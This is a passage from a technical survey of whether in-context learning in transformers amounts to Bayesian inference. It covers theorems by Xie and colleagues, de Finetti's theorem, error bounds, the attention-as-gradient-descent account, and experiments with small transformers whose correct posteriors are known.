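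Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the link between reward and condition explicit by asking people for the probability that an output has some definite property and using its logarithm as the reward. With β = 1, the optimum would be the starting model conditioned on that property, as in the earlier case of inoffensive text. The condition would be only as accurate as the people's estimates. Hubinger and colleagues stress that one can condition a predictor on what an observer would record, such as camera footage of a diamond in a vault, but not directly on the diamond being there.

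## Proofs that in-context learning follows from pretraining on many sources

Pretraining text comes from many sources, and few documents are labeled with their source. A model that predicts such text as well as possible must therefore use the earlier tokens as evidence about the source. This argument takes only a line or two of probability theory, and researchers have built a Bayesian explanation of in-context learning on it. The argument is harder to extend to prompts, which look unlike the pretraining text, and to networks that predict imperfectly.

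### Predicting text from a mixture of sources

Suppose each document comes from one source z, with prior probability P(z). The probability of the next token is then an average over the sources:

P(next | text) = Σ P(next | text, z) × P(z | text)

P(z | text) is the posterior probability that the text came from source z. A model with the lowest possible log loss gives the true next-token probabilities, so it must output the average of the sources' next-token probabilities, weighted by P(z | text). This average is the posterior predictive distribution.

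For example, suppose two sources produce documents that list questions and answers. One document in ten comes from a task source, which answers correctly 80% of the time, and the rest come from a source that answers correctly 20% of the time. A correct answer is four times as likely under the task source, so the prior odds of 1 to 9 for that source become 4 to 9 after one correct answer, 16 to 9 after two and 64 to 9 after three.

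| Correct answers so far | Posterior probability of the task source | Probability that the next answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The last column shows in-context learning. The model could already do the task, and the examples only made it more probable that the document required it.

As with the table of coin forecasts, a model can get the last column right without computing a posterior. Out of 1,000 documents, about 260 begin with a correct answer, and about 100 of those also have a correct second answer. Someone who counted them without knowing that there were two sources would also get 100/260, or 0.38.

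### Prompts that join separate examples

This argument applies to text from the pretraining distribution, but prompts usually differ from that text. In the prompt about Einstein, Gandhi and Curie, "Mahatma Gandhi" comes straight after "German", which would be odd in a biography, where an occupation might come next. Xie and colleagues prove that a perfect predictor can still identify the task if each example contains enough information about it.

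In their proof, documents come from hidden Markov models, which move through a series of unobserved states. Each state produces a token, and the next state depends only on the current one. In a biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation". Each document has a single latent concept θ, drawn from the prior, which sets the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

A prompt contains n examples that share one concept, θ*. Each example has k tokens. The last token is the answer and the others are the input. The examples are independent of one another and separated by a delimiter, such as a line break. The prompt ends with a new input, and the model has to supply the answer.

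To see which concept the model will favour, Xie and colleagues compare each concept θ with θ*:

r_n(θ) = (1/n) log( P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*) )

By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of θ is proportional to P(θ) × exp(n·r_n(θ)). The exponential is always 1 for θ*. If r_n(θ) approaches a negative number for every other concept, the weights of those concepts shrink exponentially as n grows, and θ* dominates the prediction. In the example with two sources, r_n is −log 4, or about −1.39, for the source that usually answers wrongly, so its exponential is 1/64 after three correct answers.

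Each answer in that example is independent of the others once the source is known. Under a hidden Markov model, the state carries over from one example to the next, so the examples are not independent. The delimiters allow Xie and colleagues to split the prompt's probability into one factor per example, with a bounded error in each. However, these errors accumulate along with the evidence, so a longer prompt doesn't cancel them out. The proof therefore requires a distinguishability condition for every θ other than θ*:

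Σ KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up the information that distinguishes θ* from θ over the k tokens of one example. The right side bounds the error from starting each example afresh and from inserting delimiters. Suppose each token provides 0.3 units of information and the right side equals 2. Examples of five tokens provide only 1.5 units each, so the theorem guarantees nothing, however many examples the prompt contains. Examples of ten tokens provide 3 units each, and in a long prompt each one reduces the rival concept's weight by a factor of at least e on average.

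When the condition holds, as the number of examples grows without limit, the model's most probable answer converges to the most probable answer given the prompt's own concept. In that limit, the model has the lowest possible error rate. The theorem is only about the top answer, so it doesn't show that the model gives that answer the right probability and doesn't support claims about calibration. It also doesn't establish how many examples are enough.

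If concepts vary continuously, some will be too close to θ* to meet the condition. Xie and colleagues prove that the extra error still falls roughly in proportion to 1/k if either small changes in the concept have smooth effects or test inputs vary in length. Concepts that are hard to tell apart produce similar answers, so confusing them adds little error.

### What the theorem assumes

The strongest assumption is that the model fits the pretraining distribution exactly, so the theorem is a result about that distribution. Real networks only approximate it, and their errors could be largest on the prompts where accuracy matters most for the theorem. These prompts join unrelated examples, which is rare in ordinary text, so a model could predict them badly and still have a very low average loss.

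Xie and colleagues also assume that the prompt's concept belongs to the family of concepts used in pretraining, since no evidence can raise a prior of zero. When they trained small networks on synthetic text, in-context learning failed on prompts from unseen concepts.

The other assumptions are more technical. Only special hidden states produce delimiters, and no concept makes delimiters much more likely than another does. Each example starts roughly as text would start after a delimiter under θ*. The match can be looser when the best answer is much more probable than the second best. Under θ*, any hidden state can begin a document or follow any other state, and every token has some state that can produce it, so every prompt is possible. The prior covers the whole family of concepts, and all the examples have the same length.

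These conditions are demanding. The term ε_start is the natural logarithm of 1/c, where c is a lower limit on the probability that a document begins in any given hidden state. With 1,000 states, c can be at most 1/1,000, so ε_start is at least 6.9. If delimiters are about equally likely under every concept, each example must then provide more than 6.9 units of information against every rival concept. A realistic model of language would need far more than 1,000 states, which would raise this threshold. The bound is probably loose, and short examples may well work when the conditions aren't met, but the theorem wouldn't explain their success in those cases.

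### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Xie and colleagues' proof assumes latent concepts in its definition of the documents. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a latent variable follows from a symmetry in the predictions, so it doesn't have to be assumed.

A sequence of observations is exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a drug trial that records whether each patient's headache has gone after four hours. The order of the patients carries no information. In the example with two sources, each ordering of two correct answers and one wrong answer has a probability of 0.0416. Exchangeable observations need not be independent. In the same example, one correct answer raises the probability of another from 0.26 to 0.38.

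De Finetti's theorem states that, under mild conditions, an infinite sequence is exchangeable if and only if there is a latent variable θ with a prior π such that, for every n,

P(y₁, …, y_n) = ∫ P(y₁ | θ) × … × P(y_n | θ) π(θ) dθ

The right side describes a Bayesian who is unsure of θ and treats the observations as independent once θ is known. A model with exchangeable predictions therefore makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian with a prior over some latent variable, even if nobody built such a variable into the model or its training data.

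*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (2024) defines the latent variable as the limit that the model's one-step predictions approach as the sequence gets longer. If the predictor with two sources generated very long sequences by sampling from its own forecasts, the share of correct answers would settle near 0.8 in about 10% of the runs and near 0.2 in the rest, which matches the prior. If every run started with two correct answers, about 64% would settle near 0.8, which matches the posterior.

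A model can be Bayesian in this sense without learning anything. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to a correct answer whatever the prompt contains has exchangeable predictions. Its implied prior puts all its weight on one value of θ, so no evidence can change it. De Finetti's theorem guarantees that a prior exists, but in-context learning works only if that prior gives weight to the task at hand.

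The theorem also needs an infinite sequence, and *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) defines finite and infinite exchangeability separately. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and we draw both. The two orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of independent, identically distributed draws has this distribution, because such draws would sometimes give two balls of the same colour. Language models have limited context windows, so the theorem describes them approximately at best.

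A bigger obstacle is that de Finetti's representation applies to a transformer only if the model's own predictions are exchangeable, as *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) stresses. Putting the examples in random order isn't enough, and Falck and colleagues report that released models violate a condition that exchangeability implies.

A model whose predictions depend on the order of its examples could still be Bayesian. In a hidden Markov model, the state carries over between examples, so reordering them may change even a perfect Bayesian's predictions. Order effects rule out Bayesian inference that treats the examples as independent given the concept, but not every kind of inference about a latent concept.

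### Imperfect models and short prompts

Later theorists bounded the error instead of assuming a perfect predictor and an infinite prompt. In *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) start from a broader class of sources that includes hidden Markov models. The perfect predictor averages over these sources, which they call Bayesian model averaging. This part of their proof doesn't depend on the network's design, so it applies to both transformers and older recurrent networks.

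They also bound the cost of not knowing the source. A mixture gives any data at least P(z*) times the probability that the true source z* gives it. Taking logarithms, the perfect predictor's total log loss can exceed that of someone who knew the source by at most log(1/P(z*)). Averaged over t examples, the excess is at most

log(1/P(z*)) / t

With a prior of 0.1, the total excess is at most 2.3, or 0.23 per example over ten examples. With a million equally likely sources, it is at most 13.8, so even a huge number of sources adds only a modest excess. Unlike the theorem of Xie and colleagues, this bound holds for prompts of every length.

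For a real network, Zhang and colleagues add an error term for pretraining. One part comes from the network's limited ability to express the right distribution. Under smoothness conditions, this part shrinks exponentially with depth. The other part comes from the finite amount of training text. The guarantee requires that no prompt is more than κ times as common in use as it was in pretraining. They point out that a model trained on text without numbers or mathematical symbols could hardly be expected to multiply 2 by 3.

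The bound multiplies the pretraining error by κ, which is a serious weakness. Prompts that join unrelated examples may be thousands or millions of times as common in use as in ordinary text. The bound could then be too large to guarantee anything, so the mismatch between prompts and pretraining text is a problem for this theory too.

The bound also depends on how quickly earlier tokens in a text stop affecting later ones. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning* (2024) avoids assumptions of this kind by splitting the error into three parts. The first is randomness that no predictor could remove. The second comes from what the model has yet to learn about the tasks in general, and shrinks with more training sequences. The third comes from uncertainty about the particular task, and shrinks as the sequence gets longer.

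Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, give a similar result for regression, where the model predicts a number and pays the square of its error. They prove that

total error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap measures how far the model's predictions are from the posterior mean. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that a perfect Bayesian would still have after reading the examples. In the example with two sources, if the model has to predict the source's accuracy (0.8 or 0.2), the posterior variance is 0.083 after two correct answers and 0.039 after three. More examples usually reduce this variance, but more pretraining cannot.

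For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight, Wakayama and Suzuki bound the Bayes gap. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is at most of the order

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

where m is the number of features the network computes, d is the dimension of an example, α measures how smoothly the ideal prediction changes with the examples, N is the number of training prompts and p is their length. Longer training prompts shrink the middle term but leave 1/N unchanged. A model needs to see many different tasks, and a lot of data on a few tasks is no substitute.

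Wakayama and Suzuki also study prompts drawn from several families of tasks, such as linear and nonlinear functions. The error from not knowing the family falls exponentially with the number of examples, if each example favours the true family on average. In their experiments, about three examples were often enough. They infer that tests with only a few examples mostly measure whether a model recognises the task, while longer prompts also measure how well it learns the details. Good benchmark results on short prompts are therefore weak evidence that a model learns from prompts, since it could do well by recognition alone.

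Equal weighting suits exchangeable examples because an average doesn't depend on their order. However, standard transformers use softmax attention, which weights tokens unequally depending on their content, and Wakayama and Suzuki's bound doesn't cover it. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that a large softmax transformer with enough pretraining data can learn the posterior regression function, the Bayesian's average prediction for each input, as accurately as desired. The resulting predictor adapts to the difficulty of each task that the pretraining prior covers.

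### Real text and unfamiliar tasks

Any distribution over documents is a mixture of sources, because we can give every document its own source. No experiment could therefore show that text isn't such a mixture. With one source per document, the posterior only rules out documents that don't match the prompt so far, which doesn't explain how a model handles a new prompt. Reward training has a similar problem, because any model is the exact posterior for some reward. The theory is testable only when someone specifies the sources, for example by claiming that many documents share a small set of tasks and that a few examples are enough to distinguish those tasks.

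Nobody has written down such a family for real text. The proofs also take the family as given. Wu argues that Bayesian updating explains how probabilities shift among hypotheses but not how a learner got those hypotheses. A language model must get them from pretraining, and the theorems above are little help in predicting which ones it will form from messy data.

Tasks outside the family can make an ideal Bayesian confidently wrong. Suppose the predictor in the example is given a new source that answers correctly 60% of the time. Its prior includes only accuracies of 80% and 20%, and 80% fits better. After 40 answers, 24 of them correct, it gives the 80% source a posterior probability above 0.999. It then predicts a correct answer with a probability of about 0.8, when the true figure is 0.6, and more examples make it more certain of the 80% source without correcting this error.

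Xie and colleagues leave this case to future work, but suggest one way a model might go beyond its training. If a concept combines subject matter with a pattern such as copying or reordering, a model that has learned the patterns separately could apply a familiar one to new subject matter. This is plausible and would let a model do more tasks, but it depends on how networks generalise, which no proof about the pretraining distribution can establish.

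The analysis is easier for a smaller change, where the inputs differ from those in pretraining but the tasks and noise stay the same. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the Bayes gap then changes by at most a constant times the distance between the old and new prompt distributions. The constant depends on how sharply the network's output responds to its input, so the guarantee is weak for a very sensitive network.

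### Attention as gradient descent

Other researchers start from the network and try to identify the algorithm it runs. The best-known proposal is gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error fastest. Under this proposal, a transformer fits a small model to the examples in the prompt as it processes them, while its own weights stay fixed.

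Suppose each example has an input x_i and a target y_i, and the task is to find weights w so that w·x_i is close to y_i. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the average squared error gives a prediction for a new input x of

(η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x)

where N is the number of examples and η sets the size of the step. The prediction adds up the targets, weighting each by how closely its input matches the new one.

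Attention computes a very similar sum. For each token, it computes a query, compares it with keys computed from other tokens, and adds up values from those tokens weighted by how well the keys match the query. Standard attention applies softmax to the match scores so that the weights are positive and sum to 1, while linear attention skips this step. If the keys are the inputs x_i, the values are the targets y_i and the query is x, linear attention computes the sum above, up to a constant.

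Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) introduced this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, then checked whether training produces it. They trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression tasks, and its error was identical to the error of one step of gradient descent. Its weights also matched the construction, apart from differences that don't change what the layer computes. Matching weights are much stronger evidence about mechanism than similar outputs alone. But this match is for one small linear layer, and von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

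There is also a theoretical reason to expect the match. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one layer of linear self-attention can do no better than a single step of gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a related result by Ahn and colleagues, in which the optimal layer also rescales the step and each extra layer can carry out another.

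Most objections to the gradient-descent account concern whether it applies to real language models. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) points out that the equivalence relies on linear attention, whereas practical transformers use softmax. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveys further criticisms. Deutch and colleagues found only a weak correlation between in-context learning and gradient descent, and criticised the metrics and baselines used in an influential earlier comparison. Shen and colleagues showed that the hand-built weights have properties unlike those of real models, and that in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to the order of examples. Fu and colleagues argued that transformers implement something closer to Newton's method, which uses the curvature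 of the error as well as its slope and needs far fewer steps than gradient descent.

### When the two accounts agree

The Bayesian account describes the best prediction, and the gradient-descent account describes a way to compute one. Both can be true, and they often are on linear tasks with normally distributed weights and noise. For these tasks, the posterior mean is the ridge regression solution, which minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. If the weights are independent with equal variance and a prior mean of zero, λ is the variance of the noise divided by the prior variance of the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that a model trained on many such tasks can learn "how much to trust" the examples as well as how to fit them.

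A task with one weight shows when one step of gradient descent matches the posterior mean. If the noise and the prior both have a variance of 1, then λ = 1 and the posterior mean is Σxy / (Σx² + 1). For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), this is 10/6, or 1.67. One step of gradient descent from zero, with a step size of 1/6 on half the summed squared error, gives the same answer. For the examples (1, 2) and (1, 2), the posterior mean is 4/3, or 1.33, but the same step gives only 0.67. Repeating the step with the ridge penalty included gives 1.00, then 1.17, and approaches 1.33.

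A single layer with a fixed step size can therefore match the posterior on the inputs it was trained for but not on others. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) finds that a linearised model of attention matches the best linear Bayesian predictor when nothing changes between training and use, but departs from it when the spread of the inputs changes. A mismatch in the distribution of tasks or the level of noise matters less as the prompt gets longer, because the examples outweigh the prior.

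Larger networks can do better. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, show how to build a transformer that takes gradient steps, and a wider one that updates the exact ridge solution one example at a time. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that transformers can get close to the lowest possible Bayesian error on such tasks by approximating ridge regression. When Akyürek and colleagues trained networks, the predictions shifted from matching one standard algorithm to matching another as depth and noise varied, and approached the Bayesian answer in large networks. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a possible explanation, that small transformers approximate Bayesian inference through gradient descent and larger ones get closer because they can take more steps.

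Experiments on these linear tasks can't easily distinguish the algorithms by their answers, because gradient descent with the ridge penalty, Newton's method and the exact formula all lead to the posterior mean. The experiments also test only the mean, and a network could predict the mean correctly while being overconfident or underconfident.

Tasks with an unusual prior are more revealing. Suppose the weight is either 2 or −2, with equal probability, and the noise again has variance 1. After the single example (1, 1), the likelihood ratio in favour of 2 is e⁴, or about 55, and the posterior mean is 1.93. Ridge regression with the same prior mean and variance gives 0.8, and gradient descent without a penalty approaches 1. A network that predicts 1.93 must have learned something about the prior that ordinary gradient descent on a linear model would not use.

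## Experiments with small transformers whose correct posterior is known

Researchers who generate a network's training data themselves can calculate the posterior the network should match. They usually choose a prior over tasks, draw a task from it for each training sequence, and train a small transformer from scratch to predict the next item. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct prediction at each position of a new sequence, and measure how far the network's prediction is from it.

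In one task from Agarwal and colleagues, each sequence randomly matches 20 inputs to 20 outputs, one to one. After the network has seen 12 pairs, eight outputs remain, so the correct forecast for a new input gives each a probability of 1/8, for an entropy of 3 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, far too many for a network to memorise.

KL divergence is a safer measure of the network's error than the average gap between its entropy and the correct entropy. The entropy gap is convenient, but unlike KL divergence, it doesn't detect a forecast that has the right entropy and favours the wrong answer. For example, a forecast of 70% "yes" has the same entropy as one of 70% "no".

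### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, GINC, to accompany their theorem about prompts that join separate examples. Its 1,000 documents contain about 10 million tokens, and each document comes from one of five equally likely hidden Markov models, which are the latent concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, and tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. The correct answer was the most probable one under the prompt's concept, so a perfect predictor that knew the concept would score 100%.

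Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theorem predicts. It no longer rose with more examples when all the training documents came from one concept. In-context learning also failed when the documents had random transitions, although those documents contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. Varied text is therefore not enough without a hidden structure that earlier tokens help to reveal.

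With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens each, the results were:

| Network | Parameters | Loss on held-out documents | Accuracy on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 85% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 96% |

Xie and colleagues suggest that a larger model can be better at in-context learning than a smaller one even if its loss is no lower. The evidence is weak, because the confidence intervals of the two larger transformers overlap, and with a vocabulary of 150 tokens both score about 98%. The LSTM more clearly had the best accuracy, despite a slightly higher loss than the larger transformers. Average loss on documents therefore does not reliably predict accuracy on prompts that look unlike those documents.

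Rearranging the same four examples changed the accuracy of the smallest transformer by 10–40%. In a variant with 12 concepts and more predictable documents, adding examples initially lowered accuracy. Even an exact Bayesian predictor might show both effects to some extent with hidden Markov models. Calculating the exact posterior would have shown how much of each effect was an error, but Xie and colleagues measured only accuracy. The GINC experiments show in-context learning appearing under the conditions of the theory. They don't show that the predicted probabilities match a posterior, and they provide no evidence about internal computation.

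### Transformers trained to output posteriors

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller et al., 2022) turned this design into a practical method by training prior-data fitted networks on datasets simulated from a chosen prior. These networks can forecast from a new dataset in a single pass, without the slow sampling that Bayesian statistics often requires. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026) reports that these networks' predictions closely match exact Bayesian forecasts on several families of tasks. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024) found a similar match in predictions, which Agarwal and colleagues summarise as evidence that high-capacity transformers often mimic the Bayesian predictor.

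Agarwal and colleagues provide much more precise measurements. On the matching task, the entropy of the predictions made by a transformer with 2.67 million parameters differed from the correct value by only 0.003 bits on average. However, the task is easy, because a network can get the forecast exactly right by tracking which outputs have appeared and dividing the probability evenly among the rest.

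Their task with hidden Markov models is harder because the hidden state can change between symbols, and the correct posterior has to account for that. Suppose there are two states, A and B, the current probability of A is 0.8, and the state has a 90% chance of staying the same at each step. Before the next symbol, the probability of A falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. If that symbol is twice as likely in B as in A, the probability falls further, to 0.59. The network has to do the equivalent with five states. Each sequence uses a new hidden Markov model, described in a header.

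A transformer trained on sequences of 20 symbols had an average entropy error of 0.000075 bits. On sequences of 50 symbols, the error grew to 0.029 bits but did not jump after the twentieth symbol. This suggests that the network had learned a general updating procedure rather than a separate answer for each position.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared different kinds of network:

| Network | Error on matching (bits) | Error on hidden Markov models (bits) |
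|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| Network without attention or recurrence | 1.85 | 0.40 |

Mamba is a newer recurrent design whose updates depend on the input. The LSTM did no better on hidden Markov models than a network that cannot process a sequence step by step, which is surprising given its lead on GINC. A likely reason is that GINC's five hidden Markov models never change, so a network can store them in its weights, whereas here it must read a new one from each header.

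The transformer's error in this comparison is about 650 times the 0.000075 bits above, although the two transformers are almost the same size. Agarwal and colleagues had optimised the more accurate one for the task. They also report two averages that are hard to reconcile, a KL divergence of 0.00011 and a total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give the same event) of 0.018. A divergence that small would limit the distance to about 0.007. Both reported figures are small, so the close match probably stands, but claims of exactness to four decimal places deserve some caution.

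### Choosing between classes of hypotheses

Each of the tasks above uses only one kind of rule. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) uses two, so the network must infer the kind of rule as well as the rule itself. Half of the sequences use a rotation, which adds a fixed number to every input and wraps around after 15, and the other half use an arbitrary one-to-one matching of 16 numbers.

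The first pair is equally probable under a rotation and an arbitrary matching, so the posterior probability of a rotation stays at 0.5. A second pair that fits the same rotation has probability 1 under a rotation and 1/15 under an arbitrary matching, which raises the posterior to 0.938. A third such pair raises it to 0.995. The correct forecast therefore becomes confident long before the pairs rule out an arbitrary matching.

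A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned this with an entropy error of 0.12 bits, and one with 152 million reached 0.005 bits. Dalal and colleagues then replaced the numbers with symbols whose meanings changed in every sequence, and added a header that gave the symbols' order. The transformers failed on this version, although an exact Bayesian would do as well as before because the header contains all the missing information.

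| Structured class | Error with numbers (bits) | Error with changing symbols (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplication by a fixed number | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Swaps, where if 3 gives 9 then 9 gives 3 | 0.011 | 0.009 |

To handle swaps, a model only has to check whether the current input appeared earlier as an output, which takes no arithmetic. For rotations, a transformer with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits. Giving the symbols a fixed meaning brought the error down to 0.009 bits, so unfamiliar symbols were not in themselves the problem. A network trained only to translate symbols into numbers was soon right every time, so reading the header was not the problem either. But when the task was to translate a symbol, add a number and translate back, accuracy reached only 18.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

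Even with ordinary numbers, the transformers failed to detect rules of the form y = ax + b modulo 17. The error was 1.11 bits with 2.8 million parameters and 1.12 bits with 25 million. Dalal and colleagues didn't try the training schedule that had sped up learning on rotations, so a better method might succeed.

These failures matter for the theory because every network was trained to minimise the same log loss, and the exact posterior predictive distribution was the optimum in each case, yet some networks ended more than a bit away from it. The successes show only that the networks' predictions matched the correct ones, because Dalal and colleagues calculated the network's probability for each class from its output and did not look for it in the activations.

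### Representations of the posterior

Agarwal and colleagues examined the internals of their networks. On the matching task, the outputs of the attention layers came to lie along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the correct posterior. Removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold, and the network depended heavily on a single attention head in the first layer. They conclude that the first layer sets out the hypotheses and later layers eliminate them one step at a time.

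The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Entropy is 3 bits whichever eight outputs remain, so activations can encode it without encoding which outputs those are. Deleting a layer shows that the network needs it, but not what it computes. A stronger test would write a different posterior into the activations and check whether the forecast changes to match, much as Tsvilodub and colleagues did with preferences over flights. The most direct evidence that a network represents the hypotheses themselves comes from Mamba, whose final activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state. This is also a correlation, and a linear probe on those activations explained only 40% of the variation in entropy.

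The researchers searched for similar patterns in larger pretrained models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) reports that the main direction of variation in the last layer correlates with the entropy of the next-token prediction. That is not very surprising, since the last layer has to produce the prediction.

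Agarwal and colleagues gave Pythia-410M, a small open model, up to eight labelled words, such as "happy is positive", and calculated a posterior from a simple statistical model of the labels. Removing the direction linked to entropy destroyed the geometric pattern but did not do comparable damage to Pythia's Bayesian-like behaviour. They infer that the direction is a readout of uncertainty and that the computation is spread more widely. The result does not show whether Pythia computes a posterior.

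### Memorising the training tasks or solving new ones

When a researcher trains a transformer on a fixed list of tasks, there are two reasonable candidates for the correct posterior, each with a different prior. One prior covers only the tasks on the list, and *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting forecasts the memorising predictor. The other prior covers the whole distribution from which the researcher drew the tasks, and gives the generalising predictor.

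Suppose the training data come from two urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 80%, and the researcher drew these percentages from a uniform distribution. Ten draws from a new urn then produce six red balls. The memorising predictor gives the 80% urn a posterior probability of 0.94 and forecasts red with probability 0.76. The generalising predictor forecasts red with probability 7/12, or 0.58, which is a much better estimate if 60% of the new urn's balls are red.

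Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression tasks. With few distinct training tasks, the transformers behaved like a predictor that had memorised those tasks. Beyond a threshold number of tasks, they behaved like ridge regression instead and solved new tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest Bayesian account, because the memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. Raventós and colleagues called the result non-Bayesian because the transformers generalised by missing the optimum of their training objective.

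Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced the pattern with urns, regression and classification. They also confirmed that, with an intermediate number of tasks, a network first generalises and then switches to memorising as training continues. To explain both effects, they treat training as a comparison between the two predictors:

log odds of memorising = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G measure the predictors' complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data needed to run each one. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the networks' behaviour.

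Early in training, the complexity penalty outweighs the difference in fit, which favours the simpler, generalising predictor. As N grows, the memorising predictor's better fit can outweigh the penalty. Adding tasks to the list makes the memorising predictor more complex and shrinks its advantage in fit, so the switch comes later. With α = 0.5, doubling the penalty and halving ΔL would multiply the N at which the switch occurs by 16. If the two predictors become similar enough, the switch may never occur in practice.

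With three constants fitted for each set-up, the formula predicts the networks' outputs very well. Its average R² was 0.97 for regression, and in all three settings the weight it gives to memorising correlated at 0.98 or above with the networks' measured closeness to the memorising predictor. It also accounts for the finding that wider networks memorise more. But the formula only describes behaviour, so it doesn't show that a network contains two predictors and averages them. It also assumes that only these two strategies are available, which was roughly true in the chosen tasks but might not be in others.

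Wurgaft and colleagues think the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. This is reasonable, but it makes the label "Bayesian" less informative, since it can apply to the networks whether they memorise or generalise. The label is still informative here because the researchers defined the memorising and generalising predictors beforehand and estimated their complexity without looking at the networks.

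### Setting the prior through the prompt

A prior-data fitted network learns its prior during training, so users who want a different prior normally have to retrain it. Zhu and colleagues' transformer instead has to infer the prior from its prompt, which contains 20 other datasets whose tasks come from the same prior, followed by the examples of the target task.

The prior matters most when there are few examples. In the regression task, the noise variance is 0.25 and each weight has a prior variance of 1. With a single weight and the example (1, 4), the posterior mean is 3.2 if the prior mean is 0, and 4.2 if the prior mean is 5. A network that doesn't use the other datasets can't give the right answer in both cases.

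In training, the prior mean ranged from −8 to 8. Within this range, the transformer's forecasts had a negligible KL divergence from the exact ones at every prompt length. They closely matched those of a standard Bayesian method that, like the transformer, had to infer the prior mean from the 20 datasets. Matching these predictions is demanding because the network has to learn about the prior and the task together.

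When the prior mean fell outside the range and the target task had few examples, the transformer did better than the Bayesian method, which gives any mean outside the range a prior of zero. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the transformer extrapolates. If so, it does better because it departs from the posterior for its training prior.

### Deciding when to consider more hypotheses

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, study a learner that can pay to consider a wider class of rules. The inputs are the numbers 1 to 16, each label is 0 or 1, and 8% of the labels flip at random. The learner begins with threshold rules, which label every number from some point upwards as 1. It can pay to add interval rules, which label only a middle stretch as 1. Roughly, paying is worthwhile when

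H × ( pΔ − (1 − p)δ ) > price

where H is the number of forecasts left, p is the posterior probability that the learner needs the wider class, Δ is the gain per forecast if it does, and δ is the loss per forecast if it does not. With p = 0.9, Δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the expected gain is 0.265 per forecast. At a price of 4, expanding makes sense with 20 forecasts left, but not with ten. A learner can thus be almost sure that its hypotheses are inadequate and still be right not to expand them.

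Small transformers learned to make this decision well, even when the final score was their only training signal. They lost 0.04 to 0.09 nats per episode compared with a near-optimal policy, while a rule that expanded at a fixed level of evidence lost 1.19 nats. Exact Bayesian predictors supplied the forecasts, so this test measured the transformers' decisions, not whether their own forecasts would match the posterior.

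Li and colleagues trained other transformers to predict the labels themselves. A quarter of the original training episodes used interval rules. After 20,000 further training steps without them, one network's forecasts matched those of a Bayesian whose prior for interval rules was about 4 in 100 million. Although the network no longer used the evidence for an interval rule in its forecasts, a probe could still read that evidence from the activations. Training for 2,000 steps on the original data restored the earlier behaviour.

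When the training objective was changed so that the reward equaled the probability the network gave to the observed label, the network's implied prior stayed the same, but its log-odds grew by a factor of eight to ten. A factor of eight turns a forecast of 70% into 99.9%.

### Models trained on web text

Matching a known posterior shows that a transformer's weights can implement the calculation and that gradient training can find such weights. But the networks in these experiments train on millions of sequences from one narrow family of tasks, drawn from the same prior used to score them. Web text mixes many tasks in unknown proportions, so these results don't show that models trained on it make the same calculation.

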